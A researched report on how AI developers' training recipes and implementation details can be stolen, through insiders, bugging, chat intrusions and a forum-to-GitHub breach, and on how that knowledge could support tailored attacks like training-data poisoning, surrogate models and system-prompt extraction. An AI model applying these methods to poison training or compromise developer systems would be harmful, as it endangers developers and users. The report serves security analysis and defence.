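# Theft of training know-how from AI developers, and the tailored attacks it can enable

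## What AI developers keep secret, and what an attacker could do with it

A large language model is a computer program that generates text after training on a very large body of writing. The company that builds one usually keeps the finished model to itself, along with know-how such as the training code, the rules for choosing data, the settings, and many small facts about how the system fits together. A thief may want this know-how to build a competing model. It can also help someone design an attack on the original around the details of that one system, instead of relying on methods that work against models in general. Such an attack is called a *customised*, or tailored, attack.

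Commercial laboratories publish little about their training, so the clearest picture of what could be stolen comes from projects that publish everything, such as the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) sets out the full "model flow", meaning every stage, data point, software dependency and *checkpoint* (a copy of the model saved part-way through training). A closed developer presumably holds the same kinds of material. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, describes such know-how as spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories, often with the same item in several of these places.

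### From raw data to a deployed model

The *training pipeline* is the sequence of steps that produces a model, together with the software that runs them. It begins with data collection. Modern models train on trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of SmolLM3, whose developers used 11.2 trillion tokens of web pages, mathematics and code over three stages. Much of this text is open to anyone. In an earlier study of how to protect finished models, RAND (2024) noted that developers often lack exclusive control of their training data because they scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. A developer can still keep secret which sources it chose, in what proportions, and which ones it tried and rejected. Some of this information is in code, but the reasons for the choices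 are more likely to be in planning documents and chat messages.

Engineers next filter the raw material. They reduce it to plain text and remove duplicates, first by web address and then by document, so that the model does not memorise repeated passages. They also apply rules of thumb to exclude unsafe material. The secrets at this stage are the rules and thresholds, which are mostly written in code because a machine has to execute them. An attacker who wants to slip harmful text into the training data could use them to work out what will get through.

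In *pretraining*, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's numbers so that it better predicts the next token. Olmo 3's developers followed this with a "mid-training" phase and an extension for longer documents, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the project's energy use. The secrets are the architecture (the network's structure before training starts), the numerical settings and the order of the data. Most of them are in configuration files, which everyone who runs or debugs the training has to read.

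*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, often example conversations that show how to respond to a request. Know-how about this stage includes its failures. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that the developers of Evon, a model aimed at Indian languages, threw away one fine-tuning run because of an error in splitting the data, and then rebuilt the curriculum. With the new curriculum, they started the second pass from a checkpoint at step 2,000 of the first, because an internal measure worsened in later checkpoints. This history would be hard to infer from the released model. At a company that published nothing, it would exist in logs and in the memories of a few engineers.

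*Reinforcement learning* adjusts the model again, using scores on its own answers. The developer's secrets at this stage are the reward signals and the choice of problems. Olmo 3's developers dropped prompts that the model already answered correctly too often to provide a useful signal. They used about 4.9 million hours of processor time on a supercomputer to generate synthetic data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They also found that a fine-tuning stage for their "thinking" model improved the ordinary assistant's mathematics and code without making its answers longer. An employee could pass that finding on in one sentence, and the recipient would not have to repeat the computing that established it.

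At *deployment*, the developer adds other parts around the model: a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text), filters, links to tools and databases, and the software that serves answers to customers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that system prompts may be relevant to security and that attackers try to extract them. These secrets are stored in the live configuration, which both operations staff and researchers need to access.

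### Weights, recipes and implementation details

The pipeline produces several kinds of secret, and a thief can do different things with each. *Model weights* are the numbers set during training that together make up the finished model. A *training recipe* is the set of choices that define a training run: data mixture, order of stages, settings, reward signals and stopping rules. *Implementation details* are facts about how one system is built, such as its base model, filters, code libraries, internal names and configuration.

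Someone who has a model's weights may still not know how it was trained. Many developers publish weights for anyone to download, but *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) notes that such releases often lack the exact data mixture, the filtering pipeline, the training order, the logs and the rejected sources. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, describes a complete release that includes checkpoints from every major stage, training configurations, data mixtures, code and evaluation protocols. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a similar release, with an inventory of how data entered the system and separate checkpoints that let outsiders inspect each step after pretraining.

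Some of these secrets are also easier to steal than others. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage, so a developer has some chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them. RAND judged the architecture harder to protect because it is far smaller and many more people need to know it. It can leave a company, in RAND's words, "in the mind of an engineer". A thief who obtains the weights can also infer some of the architecture from them.

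### What counts as an algorithmic insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term *algorithmic insights* for novel techniques, methods or design know-how that "materially improve" the efficiency, performance or deployability of AI systems. The term covers practical implementations as well as ideas. It excludes weights, raw datasets and computing power. It also excludes public knowledge, unless a company has packaged that knowledge into a proprietary implementation.

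Insights fall into three groups, according to the stage of a model's life at which they apply. *Pretraining and training-time insights* include architectures, training algorithms, methods of cleaning data at scale, and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. *Post-training insights* improve a base model cheaply. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers guide further training. *Inference and deployment insights* make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use, for example by storing its numbers at lower precision.

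Whether an insight leaks depends on four properties: its size, how many people have access to it, the medium it exists in, and its observability, meaning how far outsiders can infer it from the system's behaviour. One person can memorise a few lines of pseudocode, but a bespoke pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines. Every employee who needs an insight for their job is another person it could leak from. The medium determines how someone could steal it. If a recipe exists in code, in documentation and in its developers' heads, an attacker could break into computers, steal documents or steer a conversation with a developer. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, but anyone could notice that a model reasons at length before answering.

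Two other properties affect an insight's value. *Transferability* is how easily it carries over to other models, hardware or tasks. *Shelf life* is how long it stays valuable before better methods replace it or someone else discovers it independently, which can be weeks or years.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how much information it contains. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The mechanism is compact enough that it could leak through an overheard phone call. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has likewise said that some secrets worth $100 million may be a few lines of code, as reported in Outlook Business' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Warns of Chinese Espionage Threats*. He offered the figure as an illustration while asking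 for government help, not as a valuation.

### Building a rival, selling the secret, attacking the original

Most discussion of stolen insights is about rivals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with an adversary who quickly replicates or builds on a leading model's capabilities, and they discuss sabotage only where it overlaps with secrecy. An insight can be more useful to a rival than a model. A rival can use stolen weights immediately but gets only one model from them, whereas a better training method improves every model the rival builds afterward.

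To use the recipe, the rival also needs computing power, data and engineers, which are expensive. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Amodei, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, described an industry moving towards training costs of between $100 million and $10 billion.

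The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending only $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, but said this excluded earlier research and failed experiments. Outside analysts put the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. Amodei similarly says the model cost a few million dollars and the work around it cost billions. He runs a competitor and favours export controls on chips, so his account would not be enough on its own, but DeepSeek's own caveat and the analysts' estimate are consistent with it.

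A thief without such resources can sell the insight to someone who has them. The seller has to find a buyer and show that the insight is genuine, but does not have to train a model.

The remaining use is to attack the model the knowledge came from. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, recognises that thieves may take data for its value as intellectual property or to stage future operations. It also describes attackers who use knowledge of a target to tailor an attack, or to train a *surrogate model*, a stand-in on which they can prepare the attack without the developer seeing.

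In most cases, an attacker probably doesn't need as much computing power or staff as a rival. A rival has to get nearly every part of a training recipe right to produce a competitive model, while an attacker needs only one weakness. MITRE notes that organisations often train an open-source architecture on proprietary data, so a thief who learns which public model was used may be able to download a reasonable stand-in almost for free. Planting material in the training data, known as *poisoning*, can also take little effort relative to the size of the target, since NIST cites work in which it required only a small portion of the dataset.

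This argument has limits. A model that a company trained from scratch has no close public equivalent, and a faithful copy would cost about as much as the original, so the attacker would have to use a rougher one. Knowledge also doesn't give an attacker access, and someone who knows exactly which websites supply a training run's data still has to get material onto them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to quantify the damage from particular thefts, so their framework gives no estimate of how much an attacker would save.

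An attacker and a rival will also value different secrets. The threshold that a filter applies, or the internal name of a software package, would not materially improve anyone's AI system and so would probably fall outside RAND's definition, but it might be the most useful thing an attacker steals. How long a secret stays useful also depends on who has it. A training method that the industry abandoned a year ago is worth little to a competitor, but any weakness it left in a model persists for as long as that model stays in service. A stolen filter setting, however, becomes useless to an attacker once the developer changes it. A company that ranks its secrets by commercial value could therefore leave some of the details that matter most for attacks lightly protected.

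### How much the attacker knows

Researchers classify attacks on AI systems partly by how much the attacker knows. In NIST's taxonomy, a *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and training settings and, for generative models, its weights. This category also includes attackers who know which defences are in place. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, which researchers use mainly to test a system against the worst case. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about the system and typically can only submit queries and read the answers. A *grey-box* attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data.

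Someone who steals a recipe is a grey-box attacker, so experiments that assume white-box access overstate what a stolen recipe alone would allow, and black-box experiments leave out whatever the theft added. The term "grey-box" also covers thieves who hold different information. A thief with the data-filtering code is better placed to poison training, while one with the system prompt is better placed to manipulate the deployed product.

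NIST distinguishes what an attacker knows from what the attacker can control, which it calls capability. An attacker might control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the documents a running model retrieves, or only the queries. An attacker who cannot alter the training data or the source code may still gain from seeing them, because stronger attacks depend on that knowledge.

### Who the attackers are

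Obtaining the knowledge also takes resources. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, RAND divided attackers into five classes of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same classes to insights, using them to rate 44 possible routes of theft and set matching levels of protection. The classes mark points along a continuum, and the figures are upper limits for a single operation.

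| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or access from a job inside |
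| OC4, standard operations by leading state groups | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 people, years ahead of public methods | Years | $1 billion | State-level access built up over decades |

These budgets cover only the theft, not the use of what is stolen, but it is still useful to compare them with training costs. Every class below OC5 has less to spend on an operation than the $78 million reported for training GPT-4. A government behind an OC4 operation could find that money elsewhere, but a criminal group at OC3 most likely could not. The group would have to sell what it steals or use it against the original model. If so, the thieves who might become rivals are mainly states and large companies, but much smaller groups could also carry out tailored attacks.

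OC3 is also the most mixed class. RAND grouped insiders with professional syndicates because robust defence against either takes a similar investment. An employee acting alone has far less money and attack expertise than a syndicate, but a senior member of a research team can already open repositories that a syndicate would spend months trying to reach.

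## Theft by people on the inside

An employee who works on a training recipe can take it without breaking into anything, by copying files, photographing a screen, or remembering the important parts and repeating them to someone else. An outsider can get the same knowledge through the employee by offering money, striking up a friendship or listening in on a meeting. The specialists who advised RAND on the theft of know-how considered these human routes the most serious threat. Public evidence about them comes mostly from a few court cases, which differ considerably in what the person allegedly took and how much has been proved.

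### RAND's 44 routes and how experts rated them

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of acquiring an algorithmic insight without authorisation and sort them into nine categories. Their definition covers an insider who had every right to see the material but no right to pass it on. They took 38 of the routes from RAND's earlier study of model weights, including unpatched software, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers. They added six that apply specifically to insights:

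- former employees who take what they know to another organisation
- *elicitation*, in which someone steers an apparently innocent conversation towards sensitive matters
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding a recording device inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- planting material in training data so that the finished model later leaks secrets.

All but the last depend on people, or on seeing and hearing what people do. That is often enough to steal an insight, because many insights are compact.

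The study classes seven of the 44 routes as human intelligence. Besides former employees and elicitation, these include bribery, extortion, seduction, training an agent to win a job at the company, and gaining leverage over the company through investments or grants.

The ratings come from an exercise built around a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. RAND recruited 20 specialists, ten of whom attended while the other ten contributed separately. Participants judged, yes or no, whether each route was feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker, and whether defences could counter it. RAND added up the answers and converted them to a scale from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). It then used the difference between the attackers' perceived capability and the perceived strength of the defences to adjust the levels of protection it recommends. RAND also interviewed eight experts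 for 45 minutes each.

Participants judged several routes feasible even for amateurs, the weakest class of attacker. These included exposed passwords, badly configured systems, tricking staff into helping, tampered software packages and former employees. These routes succeed mainly through the defender's mistakes, so the attacker needs little skill.

Workshop participants worried most about human intelligence. Much of their concern was about employees who do not intend to betray anyone. Researchers work in a field that values openness. They discuss their work at conferences and over dinner, and may not know which details their employer regards as secret. Technical controls do little to stop leaks in conversation. Former employees may not realise that a technique they use out of habit was proprietary.

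It is hard to say how far ahead of the other categories human intelligence came, because the appendix that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite for the full scores deals with compartmentalisation and contains no scores. Readers also cannot see how much the participants disagreed.

The sample is also small. With 20 respondents, one changed answer moves the share of yes answers by five percentage points, and the yes-or-no format gives hesitant and confident answers the same weight. The group's make-up probably mattered too, since it included three specialists in human-intelligence attacks but only one AI researcher. When asked a related question, whether expensive physical security is worth having, some participants from conventional cybersecurity were doubtful, while those from the intelligence community mostly thought it essential. A different 20 people might well have produced a different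 ranking of the categories.

The exercise is therefore reasonable evidence that informed people find these routes plausible, but weak evidence of how often anyone uses them. Reading over someone's shoulder is one of the few routes with a measured success rate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by the Ponemon Institute, in which testers at 46 companies in eight countries obtained sensitive information by sight in 91 per cent of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes. But this result concerns office secrets in general, and someone who glimpses a password or customer list is still far from having a usable training recipe.

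### How spies approach staff

AI companies already train their employees to expect such approaches. A *Wall Street Journal* report carried by the Indian newspaper Mint describes a scenario that OpenAI presents to its staff. A spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground, keeps turning up, and works questions about the employee's job into the small talk. In other sessions the company has warned of people who offer money, eavesdrop in cafés or attempt seduction. It asks employees to wipe whiteboards after use, in case someone has recruited the cleaning staff, and not to wear its logo outside the office. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

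These are training materials, so they show what the companies fear, not how often it happens. Some of the experts quoted in the same report have a commercial interest in the subject. One runs a start-up that sells software for detecting insider risk, and another has invested in that start-up. A third, whose firm does security assessments, said that for every person caught there are "half a dozen out there", but gave no basis for the figure.

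Spying by an insider has been proven in at least one case at a technology company, although it did not involve AI. In 2022 a US jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about users connected with critics of the kingdom in return for hundreds of thousands of dollars. He received a 42-month prison sentence. A buyer can use such information straight away, but a stolen training technique is useful only to someone who understands it, so a spy service would probably look for a more specialised recruit.

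### Linwei Ding and Google's computing clusters

In the most fully documented theft from an AI developer, prosecutors could not prove that anyone had recruited the thief. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the systems that run its AI data centres. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. They cited more than 1,000 files in the 2025 indictment and presented evidence of more than 2,000 pages at trial.

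Prosecutors told the jury that Ding copied the contents of company documents into Apple's Notes application and turned them into PDF files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. Software that monitors a network for outgoing company documents would probably have had more trouble recognising these PDFs than the originals. A Google engineer's upload to Google's own cloud service may also have looked unremarkable. Prosecutors also alleged that while Ding was in China, an intern used his identity card to make it appear that Ding was at his office.

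The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft* gives the sequence of events that prosecutors presented at trial. Around June 2022, within weeks of the first uploads, Ding was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was founding his own company in China and acting as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* names the two companies as Rongshu and Zhisuan, and quotes a Zhisuan document that proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer. Federal agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, eight months after the last upload, after Google had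 reported him to the FBI, according to The Wire China.

The documents described hardware and the software that runs it. They covered Google's custom AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a network card that speeds up communication inside its clusters, and the program that coordinates thousands of chips as one supercomputer. The prosecutors' list includes no fine-tuning recipe, data mixture or set of reward signals, so an attacker would have learned nothing from the documents about how Google filters its data or shapes a model's answers. A competitor with enough money and access to chip manufacturing could have used the documents to plan a data centre. An attacker looking for weak points in the machines that train Google's models might have found the account of the cluster software helpful, but would still have needed a way into those machines.

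Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Under US law, *theft of trade secrets* requires that the thief intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner. *Economic espionage* requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one. The maximum sentence for each count is 10 years for theft and 15 years for economic espionage.

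Before trial, Ding tried to have the espionage charges dismissed, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft and that he had never disclosed anything. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, holding that the statute does not require a government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts.

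On 20 August Chhabria threw out half of that verdict, the seven espionage convictions, but found the evidence of theft sufficient, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The espionage convictions failed largely because Ding did his copying between May 2022 and April 2023, and the signs that he hoped to help Chinese state bodies came later. In late 2023, for example, he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he planned to help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. The judge also saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he meant to hand trade secrets to anyone in it, according to passages of the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Some press accounts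 still say that he gave the material to China, which goes further than the court did.

The ruling may make economic espionage hard to prove against employees who take files first and look for backers later. An engineer who copies documents as insurance, with no buyer in mind, has no foreign beneficiary at the time of the theft. The Chinese government might have gained if Ding's plans had succeeded, but prosecutors had to show what he knew or intended while he was copying.

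On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge said did not fully reflect the seriousness of what Ding had done. He called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that less than two weeks earlier he had described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Both descriptions have some support in the record. Ding copied steadily for almost a year, but he then promoted his plans to investors in terms that more or less identified the source. Ding is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network.

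Based on the evidence that survived, Ding took the material for himself and for the companies he was involved with. No attack on a Google model is publicly known to have used it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the case as an example of the risk from former employees, but it fits only loosely because Ding did all of the copying while Google still employed him.

### xAI, Xuechen Li and what a company has to prove

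Elon Musk's company xAI has sued over material much closer to a training recipe. It alleges that Xuechen Li, one of its engineers, took and disclosed its techniques for reinforcement learning and post-training. According to Mint, Li went to OpenAI. xAI also brought a claim against OpenAI, but a court dismissed that claim in June 2026. Such disputes are becoming common as engineers move between AI companies, and OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over similar claims about departing employees.

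A company that sues under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has to prove that it had a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. Almost any technical or business information can qualify, written down or not, so a training recipe is eligible in principle. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot easily find it out by legitimate means. A developer that posts its recipe in a channel open to the whole company may struggle to show that it took reasonable measures. Techniques that are already in published papers do not qualify, however carefully the developer guards its own copy.

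*Misappropriation* means acquiring the secret by improper means (such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of confidence), or disclosing or using it without permission. The person must have known, or had reason to know, that the secret was obtained improperly or was subject to such a duty. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful. Several AI laboratories often work on the same problem and arrive at similar methods within months, so if a rival's model starts to behave like the plaintiff's, the rival may have used a stolen recipe or had the same idea independently.

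A plaintiff suing the new employer has to prove that the company itself acquired or used the secret. Proof that an engineer left with confidential files is not enough. The plaintiff could show, for example, that the company's managers asked for the material or that the engineer used it in his new job. Most of this evidence would be inside the company, where the plaintiff cannot see it when it files the suit. The dismissal of xAI's claim against OpenAI does not settle what Li himself did, and xAI's account of that is an allegation.

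Much of what makes a departing engineer valuable is beyond the reach of these laws. Under the federal statute, a court needs evidence that someone is likely to misuse a secret before it can bar them from a new job; their knowledge alone is not enough. An engineer who remembers that a certain order of training stages worked badly will still know it at a competitor, and it would be difficult to show afterwards that the memory had influenced a decision.

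The legal tests also fit commercial rivalry better than attacks on a model. A company could have trouble showing that a filter threshold has economic value to anyone else, even if it would help someone poison a training run. Criminal trade-secret theft also requires the thief to intend an economic benefit to someone other than the owner. A person who took a recipe only to sabotage the model might not meet that condition, unless somebody was paying for the sabotage. The offence of economic espionage covers more kinds of benefit but applies only where a foreign government stands to gain. Prosecutors could still use computer-crime laws if the person broke into a system, but those laws are less likely to help against an employee who was allowed to use it.

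If xAI's allegations are correct, this is the case in which an insider took the knowledge that could most directly help someone attack a particular model. The alleged destination was a competitor, which would have had a commercial reason to want better training methods but no obvious reason to attack xAI's models. No such attack is publicly known, but one could have happened without being linked to the theft, because an attacker who prepared privately on a surrogate model would leave little evidence connecting the two.

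### The recording device at OpenAI

In the most recent of the three cases, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco on 30 September 2026. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the television. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*. On 9 October federal authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, and the company dismissed him the same day.

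Prosecutors allege in their complaint that Alfozan asked an internal tool which rooms the company's leaders met in, and that someone used a chatbot account associated with his wife to get advice on building and hiding a recorder. No camera covered the room when the recorder was hidden there. The company installed one afterwards, and prosecutors say it filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. They also say he had no authority to enter the room, which only executives and their assistants could book. His job gave him access to the building and a way to find out where the leaders met, but he was not supposed to hear their conversations.

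Alfozan is charged with illegally using a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged him with economic espionage or stealing trade secrets. To convict him of interception, they do not have to show that the conversations contained anything valuable or that he intended to help a company or a government. His first lawyer stressed this difference when officials, including the director of national intelligence, presented the arrest as a matter of national security.

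Early hearings nevertheless focused on his connections with Saudi Arabia. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October. Alfozan, his wife and their son had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, and the Saudi consulate had offered to pay his entire bond. Prosecutors said that a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project there. His lawyers replied that his wife's immigration status required her to leave by 12 October and that he was about to start parental leave.

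Investigators recovered no files from the memory card in the device, but prosecutors said in a November filing that Alfozan's computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations at OpenAI throughout September. According to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, they allege that he uploaded some to Dropbox, used AI to transcribe them, and renamed the files according to their contents. They also reported finding photographs on his phone of a partnership document marked "confidential". Prosecutors say the device was installed only around 28 September, so most of the month's recordings must have come from another source. OpenAI found the device within two days, but if the filing is accurate, the recording had begun much earlier.

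The case for espionage has weakened so far. In November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. This does not contradict the earlier statement, since an engineering lead might hold such material for his work. Alfozan's current lawyer expects most, if not all, of the government's concerns to prove unfounded. The court has set the trial for 20 January 2027, though the defence intends to ask for a delay.

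The material Alfozan is alleged to have taken consists of recorded speech. Prosecutors have said some of the recordings contain "what may be trade secrets", but have not said publicly whether they concern training methods, product plans or business deals. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Nobody has established who he would have made the recordings for, and no later attack on an OpenAI model is known.

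Even so, the allegations show that this kind of theft could require little equipment. The device was a model that sells for $24, well within the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for its weakest class of attacker. Hidden microphones are an old method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a carved seal that the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow in 1945, which contained a listening device found only in 1952. Someone once had to listen to everything such a device picked up. If prosecutors are right about the transcripts, software could now do most of that work, and one person could search a month of meetings for the few minutes when somebody explained how a model was trained.

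## Break-ins, suppliers and accidental leaks

Employees of AI companies explain their work to each other in writing as well as in meetings, so an outsider who gets into a company's chat system may learn as much as they would by secretly recording its meetings. Outsiders can also get know-how through services connected to an employee's account, business software that a developer buys, or contractors who help train its models. Occasionally a developer publishes the material by mistake.

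### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's messages

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its AI. The New York Times disclosed the incident in July 2024, in an article that also appeared in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Two people familiar with the incident told the Times that the details came from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. They said the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI stores and builds its models.

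Reuters later reported, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that the hacker took details about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker reached only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace chat service.

These accounts are compatible, because a channel open to every employee can still contain information the company keeps from outsiders. OpenAI's answer was about how widely it had shared the messages internally, which is a poor guide to their value. Neither article describes the messages, so the hacker may have found a few remarks about GPT-4's architecture or a fairly full account of part of its training recipe.

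OpenAI's executives told staff about the intrusion at a company meeting in April 2023. They did not announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also thought the intruder was a private person, and they knew of no link to another country's government. OpenAI did not report the theft to law enforcement, including the FBI, so this view rests on its own assessment. Even if it was correct, the hacker could have sold the details or passed them on.

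Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, argued that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He had written a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", and after the intrusion he shared it with some of the company's directors. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He said the stated reason was that he had leaked other information, but the real reason was political. The company said that his security concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his later claims.

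Stolen internal discussions can be useful even without the code they refer to, since engineers are more likely to explain their choices in messages than in code. A rival with its own engineers would have to rewrite most of the code to suit its own systems, so it may most need to know that a certain method worked, or that an expensive one failed.

An attacker might search the same channels for different messages, such as those in which engineers report faults, complain about a data source they do not trust, or warn colleagues that a filter lets too much through. Someone who reads such a message knows where to start looking for a weakness. But chat is also full of guesses, abandoned plans and unexplained internal names. The attacker would still have to check whether the fault existed in the released model, and would probably need the code or the configuration files to find an exact setting.

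### From OpenAI's public forum to its code

In July 2026, three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron, known online as rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, used OpenAI's public discussion forum to reach its internal code in less than 72 hours (*Hacking OpenAI*, 2026). They chose the forum because people could sign in to it with their OpenAI accounts, and they suspected that this connection might lead to the company's other services.

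On 23 July the researchers found a flaw in how the forum's software, made by Discourse, handled certain image files. Two days later they controlled the forum's server. It held users' sign-in tokens, which are strings of characters that a website uses to recognise someone who has already logged in. Because of a separate mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system, the tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. At least one employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to the company's private code on GitHub, a service that stores software and tracks changes to it. The researchers used that employee's Codex to propose a change to the code. OpenAI and Discourse have since fixed the faults.

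The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI on the morning of 25 July, entered the employees' accounts that afternoon to show its extent, and then stopped. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report and later paid them $6,500. It said the payment covered only the fault in its sign-in system, because its rules for outside testers had explicitly excluded the forum.

The researchers used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the technical work. According to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint, they first asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write code that would exploit the flaw, but it failed. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day it had found a way to do it. People carried out the remaining steps by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*.

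The researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI, according to Infobae, well within the $10,000 budget that RAND assigns to a single professional opportunist. Infobae's figure excludes the labour of three specialists. The researchers also had a version of Claude that Anthropic offers only to qualified security practitioners. That restriction may not be much of an obstacle to criminals, because the security firm ThreatDown has found illicit access to such accounts on sale for as little as $800.

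The researchers could read files in OpenAI's main code repository through the employees' accounts. rootxharsh and colleagues say they could in theory also have reached any other service an employee had connected, including Slack and email, but they did not test this. They describe the proposed change as a way to prove their access without learning anything sensitive. Tom's Hardware reports that they neither studied nor downloaded the source code.

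OpenAI said that its review of GitHub had found "limited reads" of private-repository metadata and code changes. Metadata is information about files, such as their names and authors. The finding does not necessarily contradict the researchers. A coding assistant has to look up a repository before it can propose a change there, so GitHub could have recorded some reads that no person saw. The researchers may also have seen a little more than they remember or acknowledge.

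Hacktron therefore showed that an intruder could have read the code, but there is no evidence that any know-how left the company this way. The proposed change would have added the team's name and two links to a documentation file, and nobody at OpenAI accepted it. In *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, Plumb (2026) stresses the difference between what a coding agent can read and what it can change. A thief only needs to read the code to steal a training recipe, but someone who wanted to tamper with the training software would also have to get the change past a reviewer.

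### Who could read OpenAI's shared repository

OpenAI keeps most of its code in a *monorepo*, a single repository that many projects share. People familiar with the company's systems told the Wall Street Journal that the monorepo holds OpenAI's algorithmic secrets, the techniques that make its models faster and more efficient. They did not think it contained model weights.

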